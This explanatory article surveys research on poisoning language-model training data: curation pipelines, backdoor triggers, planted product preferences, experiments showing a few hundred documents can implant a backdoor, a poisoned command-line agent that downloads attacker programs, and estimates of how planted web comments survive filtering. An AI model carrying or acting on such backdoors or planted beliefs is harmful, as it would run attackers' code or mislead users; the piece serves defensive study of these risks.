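# Training AI models on curated or synthetic clean data to resist data poisoning

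## Data poisoning and the idea of training on clean data

Data poisoning means placing text in a model's training data to change how the trained model behaves. During training, a language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in its training text, trillions of times for a large model. After each batch of predictions, software adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Most of the text comes from the public web, where anyone can publish, so a person who wants to influence a future model can write something and wait for a developer to collect it.

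An obvious response to data poisoning is to train only on clean data, but people mean different things by that. A developer might filter the web more strictly, collect a fixed library of chosen sources, or have existing models write the training text. Each approach still requires the developer to trust something, and a good part of assessing it is identifying what that is.

### From web page to trained model

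The model Olmo 3 is a convenient example because its developer, the Allen Institute for AI, has published the data and code for every stage. Collection begins with a crawler, a program that visits web pages and stores copies. Common Crawl, a public web archive, releases such copies in large batches. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes starting from 104 batches, which held 252.6 billion documents and ran through 31 December 2024.

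The documents then go through a curation pipeline, the sequence of filters that turns a crawl into a training corpus. The Olmo team first extracted the readable text from each page's code. Simple rules then removed pages that came from blocklisted addresses, were too short or too long, were full of symbols or repetition, or were not in English. That left 38.8 billion documents, and removing duplicates cut the number to 9.7 billion. Finally, a small classifier, a program that sorts documents by patterns it has learned from examples, gave each document a quality score. The team used the scores to decide which documents to drop and which to repeat, up to seven times for the best text.

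Some of these steps happen to hinder an attacker. Pasting one long article onto ten thousand pages gains little if the pipeline deletes the copies. A short comment could escape, though, because the Olmo team's search for repeated passages inside otherwise different pages covered only those of 500 bytes or more. But a planted page that scores well may enter training several times. No step checks whether a page is true. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Anti-AI in the Wild* that such pipelines rely on the assumption that a document's surface quality reflects its content. That assumption seems fair for spam but weaker for a well-written falsehood.

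Pretraining is the long first stage of training, on this raw text. Olmo 3's pretraining mix contained 5.93 trillion tokens. About three quarters of it was web pages, and most of the rest was academic PDFs and code. Wikipedia and Wikibooks supplied 0.04%. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text fluently but does not yet behave like an assistant.

Midtraining is a shorter stage after pretraining that uses better or more specialised text. The term has no standard definition. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) uses it for any phase between pretraining and post-training, typically with less data than pretraining and more than post-training. Olmo 3's midtraining used 100 billion tokens of mathematics, code, questions with answers, step-by-step reasoning and selected web pages, more than half of which models had written or rewritten.

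Post-training turns the base model into an assistant, or into an agent that uses tools to carry out tasks. Developers give the model example answers to imitate and train it to prefer better answers to worse ones. They also have it attempt tasks and use software to reward success.

These stages differ in who can reach them. According to *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), an outsider can reach pretraining by putting text on the web, but poisoning a later stage requires access to some part of the developer's own pipeline. In practice, outsiders' text can also reach midtraining. Olmo 3's midtraining data included 22.4 billion tokens of Common Crawl pages and 5.9 billion tokens of synthetic flashcards derived from Reddit. Post-training can also draw on large numbers of human participants, as Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) note in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy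 from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, and some of those participants could be malicious.

### What an attacker might want

A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when a particular string or situation, the trigger, is present. For example, an attacker might publish pages in which every passage containing the words "violet teapot" continues in rhyming couplets. A model trained on enough of these pages might answer gardening questions normally but switch to verse whenever a question mentions a violet teapot. According to *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), the attacker tries to keep the backdoor covert by leaving the model's behaviour and abilities intact when the trigger is absent. A tester who does not know the phrase has almost no chance of typing it. Researchers who know the trigger can measure the attack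 success rate, the share of test prompts on which the planted behaviour appears.

Belief manipulation makes a model favour a claim or a product in general, with no trigger. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) gives the example of a preference for HP printers over Epson ones. Similarly, an imaginary pencil maker, Marlow, could fill hobby forums with posts saying that its pencils outlast every other brand, and a model might later recommend Marlow pencils to anyone who asks about pencils. These users can all see the result, but no single answer looks wrong, and the posts look like ordinary enthusiasm and may in some cases be true.

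An attacker may also want to make the model worse in general. Thousands of recipe pages with scrambled quantities, for example, might leave a model unable to scale a cake recipe for eight people. Vassilev and colleagues call this availability poisoning and observe that ordinary performance tests usually reveal it because the drop is large. Zhang and colleagues describe existing data-poisoning services that try to do this by answering crawlers with text and code that reads normally but contains deliberate errors. This aim can overlap with planting a backdoor, since a backdoor can make a model produce gibberish only when a prompt contains the trigger.

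### Bad text without an attacker

Much of the text that could teach a model unwanted behaviour was written by people who did not intend it to. For example, a model trained on many stories about machines lying to their makers may pick up the pattern. Misaligned web data is text of this sort, which teaches a model unwanted behaviour although nobody planted it as an attack. This can happen because a model pretrained on a broad sample of human writing acquires a broad range of tendencies, and its developer will not want all of them.

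A defence that works on misaligned web data may fail on poison, largely because an attacker can adapt. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker who can run publicly released filtering tools on a draft before publishing it. Novelists don't do this. There are many stories about deceitful machines, but they are open about their subject, so a classifier that looks for it should find most of them. If it misses a few, the harm is probably slight, since the pattern came from the bulk of the stories. The same classifier would miss the Marlow posts and the violet-teapot pages, and a small number of poisoned documents may be enough to create a backdoor.

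Provenance has the opposite weakness. A record of where a document came from and who could have changed it gives a developer grounds to exclude an anonymous forum post, but not the novel, which has a named author and a respectable publisher. Developers can also add good text. Stories about honest machines might outweigh the stories about dishonest ones, but it is hard to see how they would weaken an association with "violet teapot", a phrase that none of them contains.

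### Filtering the web

A developer who keeps training on web data but filters it more strictly relies on the filter's accuracy. Two measures of that accuracy are recall, the share of poisoned documents the filter catches, and false positives, the clean documents it removes by mistake.

Suppose a corpus holds one million documents, 500 of them poisoned. A filter removes 450 of the poisoned documents and 1% of the 999,500 clean ones, which is 9,995. Its recall is 450/500, or 90%, and 50 poisoned documents stay in the corpus. The filter removes about 22 clean documents for each poisoned one.

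A filter that catches 90% of misaligned web data may be enough, but an attacker can get more poisoned documents past a filter by publishing more of them. If the filter keeps missing at the same rate, getting *n* documents through takes about *n*/(1 − *r*) attempts, where *r* is the filter's recall, the share of poisoned documents it catches. In an experiment by the AI company Anthropic and its partners, 250 poisoned documents were enough. Getting that many through would take about 2,500 attempts at 90% recall and 25,000 at 99%. The developer can make the filter stricter, but false positives limit how strict it can be. Wrongly removing 1% of Olmo 3's 9.7 billion deduplicated documents would discard 97 million, and the losses may not fall evenly. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) repeat a warning from earlier researchers that filters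 are likely to erase the experiences of marginalised people.

Recall is also hard to measure. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes how the company Reflection trained a model called Beam, gives figures for several filters. One filter, which finds scanned pages where the text-recognition software got stuck repeating itself, has a recall of 92.0% and wrongly flags 0.06% of clean pages. The team could measure this because anyone who looks at a page can see runaway repetition. Researchers have no comparable way to tell which documents are poisoned. They can plant poisoned documents and count how many a filter removes, but this only tests the kinds of poison they thought of.

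To build the filter that scored Beam's English web pages, the team had a language model label several hundred thousand documents as worth keeping or not, then trained a smaller classifier on the labels. The classifier will probably miss whatever the labelling model tends to miss.

### Freezing a corpus of chosen sources

A developer can choose sources instead of judging documents one at a time, then freeze their contents into a static corpus, a stored, checkable dataset that takes no additions after a set date. The developer then trusts the sources and everyone who could edit them before that date.

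Publishers usually make the contents checkable with a cryptographic hash, a short code that software computes from a file and that changes if the file changes. A matching hash shows that a copy is the one the publisher released, but not that the released copy was clean. Carlini and colleagues give the example of Wikipedia, whose periodic snapshots preserve each article as it was when copied. A vandal's edit present at that moment stays in the snapshot even if a moderator corrects the article an hour later.

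Developers can freeze their training data, choose it from well-kept sources, or do both. The Beam team fixed all its pretraining data in exact order before training began, and recorded the provenance of every span of tokens. That should let an investigator trace a suspicious passage back to its source document. But about 40% of the training tokens came from general web pages, so freezing alone did not make the data clean. Using only well-kept sources would leave developers with a small fraction of the data they now use. Olmo 3's pool contained 3.69 billion tokens of Wikipedia and Wikibooks, while its pretraining mix had nearly six trillion tokens.

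### Having a model write the text

Synthetic data is training text that a model has written or rewritten. The model that writes it is the teacher, and the model that learns from it is the student. Synthetic data is attractive as a defense against poisoning because no outsider can place a document directly in the student's corpus.

Here the developer trusts the teacher, which was itself trained on data that very likely came from the web. If the teacher is biased towards Marlow pencils, the textbooks it writes may be too. When a teacher rewrites existing pages, the developer also has to trust those pages. A rewrite might well drop an odd phrase such as "violet teapot" but keep the claim about pencils, because a good rewrite is meant to preserve the original's claims.

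The Beam team used many open models to produce its midtraining data, with separate models cleaning source text, rewriting it, solving problems and checking results, so that no one model's idiosyncrasies would dominate. The team also checked answers against published solutions or by running code. Using several teacher models should help against a quirk that only one of them has, but less against an error that all of them picked up from the same web pages. The checks are also limited, since a developer can run a program to see whether it works but has no comparable test for a product recommendation.

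Real pipelines mix these approaches. Olmo 3 and Beam both used filtered web text for pretraining and model-written text in midtraining, so their developers relied on filters, sources and teacher models.

### New facts for a model with fixed data

Any clean dataset stops at some date. Olmo 3's training data includes web pages through 2024 and a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, so a model trained on it has no knowledge of later elections, prices or software versions. The developer can train the model further on newer text, which must also be vetted, or leave the weights unchanged and supply new information through the context, the text a model receives as input when someone uses it. This second approach is in-context updating, and the information can come from a document store, a web search or a memory of earlier conversations.

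A page that a filter excluded from training can still enter the model's context as a search result. The model might then repeat a false claim from the page. It might also wrongly obey an instruction in the page, which is called prompt injection. Vassilev and colleagues attribute many such weaknesses to language models receiving data and instructions through the same channel.

Poison in the context is in some ways a lesser problem than poison in the weights. It affects only the conversations in which the model reads the page, and deleting the page stops it unless the model has copied the content into a lasting memory. Poison in the weights can affect every user, and Graf and colleagues note that removing it may require retraining the model from scratch. But poisoning the context is also easier, because the attacker doesn't have to get a page through a curation pipeline or wait for the next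 model.

Clean training could help or hurt here. A model with accurate beliefs might resist a false page that contradicts them, but a model trained on few dishonest pages might be worse at recognising one. Resistance alone would not be enough, because in-context updating is meant to make the model accept claims that its training data did not contain, and a false report about last week can look just like a true one.

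## How few poisoned documents are enough

How clean a training corpus has to be depends on whether clean text dilutes the poison. Experiments since 2024 mostly suggest that, at least for simple backdoors, a certain number of poisoned documents is enough whatever the size of the corpus. If so, adding clean text gives no protection. If poison instead had to make up a certain share of the training data, an attacker would need more poisoned documents for a larger corpus, and a developer could tolerate a filter that misses a little.

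### A share of the data or a number of documents

The earlier work assumed an attacker who controls a share of the training data. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* trained models with between 604 million and 7 billion parameters (roughly, the number of weights) on data that was 0.1% poison. It tested four planted behaviours: producing gibberish, repeating the text of the prompt, complying with harmful requests, and favouring certain products or false facts. All but the last had a trigger. Clean post-training removed only the compliance with harmful requests. Gibberish was the most persistent behaviour, and still appeared after post-training when poison made up 0.001% of the data.

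Every model in that experiment trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so a poisoned share of 0.001% always meant a million poisoned tokens. The results therefore could not show whether a model trained on ten times as much text would need ten times as much poison.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* describes an experiment that separated the two. The team trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. The smallest model therefore trained on 12 billion tokens and the largest on 260 billion. The team scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each corpus. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then gibberish. As a control, the team also trained the two smaller models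 on half and on twice the usual amount of text, which varied the clean data while holding model size fixed. The team ran each of the 24 combinations three times with different random seeds, for 72 models in all.

The team measured gibberish using perplexity, which is roughly the inverse of the probability of a typical token. A perplexity of 100 means a typical token had about a 1% chance of coming next. The team had each model continue 300 test passages with and without the trigger, and counted the backdoor as working if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

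The backdoor failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every size with 250. With 250, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training, while text generated without the trigger stayed normal. According to Anthropic, which ran the experiment with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter models began to respond to the trigger after seeing roughly 100 to 125 poisoned documents. The smaller models needed somewhat more. For a given model, the number was about the same whether the training corpus was half, standard or double size.

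The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the smallest model's standard corpus and 0.00016% of the largest model's. The attack still worked even though the share fell by a factor of more than 20. The researchers suggest that a larger model sees more clean text but also learns more from each example, and that these two effects roughly cancel.

The researchers also tested whether the pattern held for a different behaviour, switching from English to German after a trigger. They used Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and resumed pretraining from a checkpoint saved midway through, with poisoned samples making up 0.1% to 5% of the data. The attack's success again tracked the number of poisoned samples the model had seen. Packing many samples into one batch made each less effective, perhaps because the model needs a certain number of separate weight updates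 to learn the behaviour.

Fine-tuning, further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples, gave a similar result. The team fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger followed them. They varied the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples and fitted a formula to the attack success rate:

success ≈ 0.86 × *n*^(−0.86^*β*)

Here *n* is the number of examples and *β* the number of poisoned ones. As *β* grows, the exponent shrinks towards zero and success approaches 86%. Success stays constant when 0.86^*β* × ln *n* does. Going from 1,000 examples to 100,000 raises ln *n* from 6.9 to 11.5, and an attacker could offset that with between three and four more poisoned examples. The team warns that other formulas would fit the data about as well, so the exact form deserves little weight. But dataset size also mattered little in OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo,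 where between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough to plant the German backdoor with over 80% success at all three sizes tested.

This pattern concerns specific planted behaviours, but *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) found that general damage to a model's predictions on clean text grows with the share of poison.

### What more clean training does to a backdoor

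In the Pythia runs, further training on clean text weakened the backdoor. The attack success rate fell quickly at first and then ever more gradually, at a speed that depended on how the team had mixed in the poisoned data. Clean training also made the backdoor more exact. Right after poisoning, strings that merely resembled the trigger sometimes made the model switch to German, but further clean training soon stopped this. The remaining backdoor was therefore harder for a tester to find by accident.

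Fine-tuning on clean data reduced the attack's success more. When the team put all the poisoned examples at the start of Llama's fine-tuning and followed them with clean ones, success fell to nearly zero within 100,000 clean examples. Training directly against the planted behaviour took fewer examples. About 100 German questions with English answers cut the success of GPT-3.5-turbo's German backdoor to below 30%. In Pythia, 2,000 brought it almost to zero.

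The second result is only partly reassuring, because the team knew which behaviour to train against. Developers know this only for behaviours that post-training already targets, such as harmful compliance. That may be why harmful compliance was the only planted behaviour that did not survive in the 2024 experiment. Developers would not write training examples against an unknown phrase that makes a model recommend a particular product.

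Clean data can strengthen a backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026), a model instructed to answer only in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers, containing no German, in reply to prompts that included the name Michael. The team then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on these lists, without the German instruction, and it never answered in German. But when they added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the instruction, the copy answered in German to 72.0% of prompts mentioning Michael and to none of the control prompts. Training on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps had no such effect.

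The proposed explanation is that the clean examples provide a contrast. In the poisoned lists, the number task and the name Michael always occur together, so the model can learn to link the German to the task. The clean lists contain the task without the German, so the name becomes the better predictor. The effect was strongest when the clean examples closely resembled the poisoned ones, and it still required a minimum number of poisoned examples. These were fine-tuning experiments with a far larger share of poison than an attacker could expect on the web, so they provide little direct evidence about pretraining. They do undermine the practice of testing a suspicious batch of data by training a model on it alone.

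### A backdoor that reaches a working agent

Gibberish is easy to measure but of limited use to an attacker, and the 250-document experiment did not put its pretrained models through realistic post-training. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* tests a more harmful behaviour through both pretraining and post-training. The team trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, using the design of Alibaba's Qwen3, on 100 billion tokens of filtered web text. They then put each model through the usual post-training stages, using only clean data, to make it a command-line agent, which converts plain-English requests into commands that run on the user's computer.

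The planted behaviour was to issue a command that downloads and runs a program chosen by the attacker. The team tried two kinds of trigger. One was a rare string, which someone would have to place in text that the agent reads. The other was ordinary text, a type of file path that a user might well mention in a request. The team ran the agent 32 times on each of about 1,000 test prompts per trigger. The table gives the share of prompts on which at least one attempt contained the command, and the share of all attempts that did. Poison made up 0.1% of the pretraining data, and each figure is the average of three training runs.

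| Model size | Ordinary text, within 32 attempts | Ordinary text, per attempt | Rare string, within 32 attempts | Rare string, per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

An attacker who can reach many users, or the same user many times, needs only one success, so the 32-attempt figure is a fair way to estimate the danger. The per-attempt figure is closer to the risk one user faces on one occasion. If the rare-string backdoor had an independent 1.8% chance of producing the command on every attempt at every prompt, about 44% of prompts would produce it within 32 attempts. Only 10.5% did, so the successes must have clustered on certain prompts or in certain training runs.

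The attack succeeded more often on larger models with both triggers, although results varied widely between runs. With the ordinary-text trigger, the success rate within 32 attempts ranged from 24.4% to 83.5% across the three 1.7-billion-parameter models, and from 87.9% to 96.7% across the 4-billion-parameter models.

Clean post-training did not remove the backdoor. In the 4-billion-parameter models with the ordinary-text trigger, the attack's success rate averaged 30.2% after pretraining and 92.0% after the first stage of post-training, and changed little after that. This is probably because a base model does not yet know the format in which an agent receives requests and issues commands, and post-training taught the models that format while leaving the planted association in place.

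Ordinary testing would not have revealed the poisoning. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on five standard benchmarks after pretraining, against 58.3% for an unpoisoned model. The post-trained agents never issued the planted command on standard command-line requests without the trigger, and they issued it in at most 0.06% of attempts on trigger-free versions of the rare-string prompts. Models trained without poison never issued it, even with the trigger present, so the poison caused the behavior.

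### How little poison the agent needed

Reaching 92.7% took far more than 250 documents. The poison made up 0.1% of 100 billion tokens, which is about 100 million tokens, or some 500,000 short documents. The team then tested smaller amounts on the 4-billion-parameter model with the rare-string trigger, training one model at each level. The success rate within 32 attempts fell from 20.0% in the full-poison comparison run to 0.8% with 50,000 documents, and was 1.4% with 2,500. At the lowest level, the per-attempt rate was 0.07%, or about one in 1,400. The effect seems real, since the same tasks without the trigger gave 0%. But the smallest dose had a slightly higher success rate than one 20 times larger, which suggests that differences between single runs are as large as the effect being measured.

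The lowest dose, 0.0005% of the corpus, was 500,000 tokens, close to the 420,000 in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* but spread over ten times as many documents. With roughly the same amount of text, the gibberish backdoor worked reliably in a base model, while the command backdoor had a slight effect in a finished agent. With 250 documents, the agents never issued the command in any of the five tested combinations of size and trigger. This does not contradict the earlier result, because those documents held only about 50,000 tokens, and the behaviour was harder to instil and had to survive post-training.

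It does show that 250 is not a universal constant. The number of documents needed probably depends on their length, the target behaviour and how much training follows. The rule that only the number of documents matters is also less certain for the agent. With 50,000 documents and the rare-string trigger, a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 40 billion tokens reached 20.8%, while the 4-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens reached 0.8%. Dilution could explain the difference, but so could chance, because each model was trained only once.

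### From these models to larger ones

Today's frontier models are far larger than any of these, and no published experiment has tested pretraining poison at that scale. The largest model in the work described here had 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens, while Olmo 3's pretraining mix alone had nearly six trillion. If 420,000 poisoned tokens were still enough in a mix that size, they would make up about 0.000007% of the data, but this extrapolates to more than 20 times as much text as the 13-billion-parameter model was trained on.

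The evidence on model size is also mixed. The command backdoor grew stronger in larger models, and the gibberish backdoor stayed about the same. Graf and colleagues, who planted preferences instead of backdoors, found that larger models lost more of the effect in fine-tuning. A model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of it, and one with 1.3 billion kept less than 15%. The results may differ because a preference shows up in ordinary answers, where fine-tuning can change it, while clean fine-tuning data never contains a backdoor's trigger.

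All the backdoors were simple. Switching language or producing gibberish requires no judgement, and the planted command was a fixed string. Nobody has shown that a few hundred documents could teach a model to insert subtle flaws tailored to each program it writes. Anthropic notes that earlier researchers found behaviours such as writing vulnerable code harder to plant than gibberish.

The main experiments also scattered their poison at random through the corpus. Real planted pages might be clustered, and a pipeline might delete some or repeat others. Position can matter a good deal. In fine-tuning runs where the size of each weight adjustment declined towards zero, poison at the very end had little effect. The agent team did not include a midtraining stage, which gives extra emphasis to selected text. It is unknown whether that emphasis would weaken a backdoor, or strengthen it if poison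 got into the selection.

These gaps leave room for hope, but I would not want a defence to depend on them.

### Behaviour that no document contains

Searching the corpus for the unwanted behaviour and removing every example cannot be a complete defence, so developers cannot rely on it to avoid counting documents. Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Winter Soldier* by teaching models to continue a secret prompt with a secret response, although the response never followed the prompt in the training data.

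The method works because training on two quite different passages can shift a model's weights in similar directions. The team calculated the direction of the shift, called the gradient, for the secret prompt and response. They then searched for other text whose gradient pointed the same way, as measured by the cosine of the angle between the two. Training on enough of that text changes a model roughly as if it had been trained on the secret prompt and response.

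They tested this on models with 135 million, 360 million and 1.4 billion parameters, with the special text making up less than 0.005% of the training tokens. A model passed if the right token was among its most likely guesses. If the test allows 20 guesses, a model that had never seen the special text would include a randomly chosen token about 0.04% of the time, since its vocabulary has about 49,000 tokens. The 1.4-billion-parameter model did so much better that the probability of getting its result by chance was below 10⁻⁵⁵. This is overwhelming evidence that the model learned something, but passing this test is easier than reliably producing the response. The team had a benign aim, which was to let the owner of a dataset use such a secret to detect that someone had trained on it.

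For now, the method has serious weaknesses as an attack. The attacker must know the target model's architecture and tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens), although text made with a model of one size also worked on models of other sizes. The text is also incoherent, and an off-the-shelf quality classifier marked all of it as low quality. Better-disguised text may be possible, but the paper does not demonstrate any.

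The number lists of Clarke and colleagues are a clearer example of the same problem, since they look exactly as expected. This kind of transfer has a different restriction, which is that the teacher and the student must start from the same model. A developer who has read every document and found no trace of a behaviour still cannot rule out that the data will teach it to a model. But neither result means that an outsider can plant arbitrary behaviour through innocent-looking web pages.

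### The recall a filter needs

The counts can be used to work out how well a filter must perform. Suppose *N* poisoned documents reach a filter and *k* of them are enough to plant the behaviour. The filter has to leave fewer than *k*, so its recall, the share of poisoned documents it removes, must be greater than 1 − *k*/*N*. If 250 documents are enough, recall must exceed 97.5% when 10,000 arrive and 99.975% when a million arrive.

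The right value of *k* is uncertain, so the table shows three. A hundred poisoned documents failed to plant the gibberish backdoor, and a cautious developer might aim to reduce the number to that level. The backdoor worked with 250 documents, and 2,500 was the smallest number that had a detectable effect on the agent.

| Poisoned documents reaching the filter | Recall that leaves 100 | Recall that leaves 250 | Recall that leaves 2,500 |
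|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 90% | 75% | no filter needed |
| 10,000 | 99% | 97.5% | 75% |
| 1,000,000 | 99.99% | 99.975% | 99.75% |

The number of poisoned documents that reach the filter depends on how many get through the earlier steps of a real pipeline. If an attacker cannot get many in, the filter's task is much easier than the bottom row suggests. Anthropic argues that the main limit on attackers is getting documents into the training data, more than the number they need. It also describes poisoning as "somewhat defense-favored", because the attacker must commit to the documents before the defender inspects them.

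The same arithmetic applies to a corpus of chosen sources, where *N* is the number of documents that one attacker could slip into them. A purity figure would be misleading, because a corpus of 260 billion tokens that was 99.999% clean could still hold 2.6 million poisoned tokens, about six times the amount that planted the gibberish backdoor.

It also matters which documents a filter misses. The gibberish documents are probably among the easiest to catch, since *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* notes that a filter for improbable text may detect them. The documents that worked best on the agent were written as ordinary technical prose, which is much harder to distinguish from clean text. If a filter missed each of 10,000 poisoned documents independently with a 2% chance, about 200 would remain, and rarely more than 240. But one attacker's documents tend to resemble one another, so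 a filter with 98% recall on a varied test set might miss nearly all of them if it has not seen that attacker's style. Even if a filter matched the 92.0% recall of Beam's filter for runaway repetition, it would let through 800 of 10,000 poisoned documents.

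## Whether ordinary web filters remove planted text

Two 2026 studies of curation pipelines that developers have published found that planted text tends to survive filtering about as often as honest text of the same kind. Graf and colleagues tracked short comments planted on other people's web pages, and Zhang and colleagues tracked text and code from tools that website owners already use against AI crawlers. Developers built curation pipelines to remove spam, duplicates and badly extracted pages, not poison, but the pipelines discard most of what a crawler collects, so they might still remove most planted text by accident.

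### From a comment box to a training corpus

A comment section lets a stranger add text to a page that someone else owns. For the comment to reach a training corpus, the page has to accept comments, the software that extracts readable text has to keep the comment, and the page has to pass the pipeline's filters. Graf and colleagues multiply the three probabilities, in a method they call HalfLife:

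P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment survives extraction) × P(page survives filtering)

They estimated each probability from pages in Common Crawl's December 2025 release. Software that recognises common comment systems found comments on 3.4% of 181,857 pages. They then replaced the real comments in stored copies of such pages with planted ones averaging 37.5 words, and ran the pages through Olmo 3's extraction tool and filters. Extraction kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and the filters kept 5.5% of those. Multiplying the three rates (0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055) gives about 0.13%. The table applies these rates to a million crawled pages.

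| Stage | Share that passes | Pages left |
|---|---|---|
| Page has comments | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| Extraction keeps the planted comment | 71.9% | 24,400 |
| Rules on length, symbols, repetition and blocklisted addresses | 28.8% | 7,000 |
| English-language filter | 40.4% | 2,800 |
| Quality classifier | 47.1% | 1,300 |

At that rate, an attacker has to try about 190,000 pages (250/0.0013) to get 250 documents into the corpus, which is how many were used to plant the gibberish backdoor. Graf and colleagues consider that feasible for someone who posts comments automatically.

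The attacker would post far fewer comments than that, because 96.6% of those pages have nowhere to post one. About 4% of posted comments (0.719 × 0.055) would reach the corpus, so planting 250 documents would take roughly 6,300 comments. Finding places to post them might be harder, because in a separate count, only about 23% of pages with comments let visitors post without creating an account. An attacker limited to those pages would have to look through about 820,000 pages to place all 6,300 comments.

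The filters barely reacted to the planted comments. They removed 94.5% of the pages with a planted comment, but they also removed 92.8% of those pages when they still had their original comments. The filters score whole pages, so a two-sentence comment under a good article benefits from the article's score. Graf and colleagues also had GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, revise planted comments over several rounds with feedback from the filters. Survival did not rise significantly, presumably because the surrounding page mattered more than the wording. One comment that passed claimed that gravity does not exist in Australia, and its page scored about 300 times the required minimum.

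The 0.13% is a rough estimate. The team posted nothing on live websites, to avoid harming them, so the estimate doesn't account for spam protection that is invisible in a stored page, which would lower the true figure. They did confirm on private copies of WordPress, which runs 85.2% of the pages with comments, that posted comments end up in the extracted text. They tested only one pipeline, and another could be stricter or looser.

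The threshold of 250 documents does not apply well to comments either. The 250 documents in the backdoor experiment contained about 420,000 tokens, while 250 comments of 37.5 words contain perhaps 12,500, or 3% of that. Those documents also contained gibberish, which a quality filter might catch more easily than the fluent questions and answers that Graf and colleagues planted. The 190,000 pages would therefore get 250 short comments into a corpus, but that may not be enough to plant a backdoor.

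Adverts do not work as a way to plant text, even though anyone can buy space on thousands of sites at once. Common Crawl stores each page as the server sends it, without running the scripts that fetch adverts. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots on stored pages and found that 92.9% were empty placeholders and none held a text advert. They then loaded 10,000 pages in a browser that ran the scripts, as some other crawlers do. This filled most slots, but usually with a separate frame whose content is not part of the page's own text. Only 5.6% of the slots had text in the page itself, all of it either Google's automatic topic suggestions or stray program code.

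### Preferences that fade and backdoors that last

Planted text that gets into the corpus matters only if it changes the model. Graf and colleagues trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on Olmo 3's web data mixed with poison. Each model's poison favoured one company over a rival: Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer over Moderna. They tested each model by comparing the probability it gave to a statement favouring the promoted company with the probability it gave to the same statement with the names swapped. They then fine-tuned each model on clean chat and safety examples and repeated the test.

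The table shows how much more often, in percentage points, a poisoned model preferred the planted company than an unpoisoned model of the same size did.

| Model size | Base model, 0.001% poison | Base model, 0.1% poison | After post-training, 0.001% poison | After post-training, 0.1% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 18.6 | 1.8 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 4.7 | 20.1 | 3.1 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 19.6 | 4.2 | 4.9 |
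| 709 million | 11.1 | 20.7 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 19.0 | 2.3 | 2.6 |

In the largest base model, 0.1% poison raised the preference by 19 points, from 52.5% to 71.5%. After clean post-training, the gap fell to about 3 points, which may be partly noise because there were only 20 test questions for each pair of companies.

The base-model results also suggest that the amount of poison matters more than its share, as with simple backdoors. Each model was trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so a fixed share means more poison for a larger model. With 0.01% poison, the 65-million-parameter model was trained on about 260,000 poisoned tokens and shifted by 9.5 points. With 0.001%, the 709-million-parameter model was trained on about 280,000 and shifted by 11.1. The share differed by a factor of ten, but the amount and the effect were similar. If that holds for larger models, adding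 clean web text will not weaken a planted preference, although post-training might remove it.

The backdoor in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, by contrast, survived clean post-training. Model size cannot fully explain the difference, because the 1.7-billion-parameter agents also kept their backdoor and were not much larger than Graf and colleagues' largest model. Lighter cleaning doesn't explain it either, because the agents went through three stages of clean post-training and the models with planted preferences went through one.

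The agent team links the backdoor's persistence to how the poison was written. Some poisoned documents imitated chat transcripts, with the trigger in the user's message and the planted command in the reply. Others were technical prose stating as fact that the trigger calls for the command. With the ordinary-text trigger, the 4-billion-parameter agents trained on the transcripts issued the command within 32 attempts on 3.2% of prompts, compared with 92.7% for those trained on the prose. The team suggests that transcripts teach a way of responding, which clean chats can overwrite, while prose teaches a belief, which nothing in post-training corrects.

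This fits the agents, but it does not obviously fit the preferences. The claim that Citroën makes more comfortable cars than Renault is also a belief, so if stated beliefs last, the version of the poison that Graf and colleagues tried without chat labels should have lasted best. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model, that version had no remaining effect after post-training, while the two versions with labels kept an effect of between 2 and 3 points.

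A likelier explanation is that training on clean chat data changes a model's ordinary answers, where a preference shows up, but the data rarely contains a backdoor's trigger. A model that learns to answer requests for advice even-handedly might lose a mild preference even if no example mentions Renault. This is a guess, and nobody has planted a preference and a backdoor in the same model to compare them.

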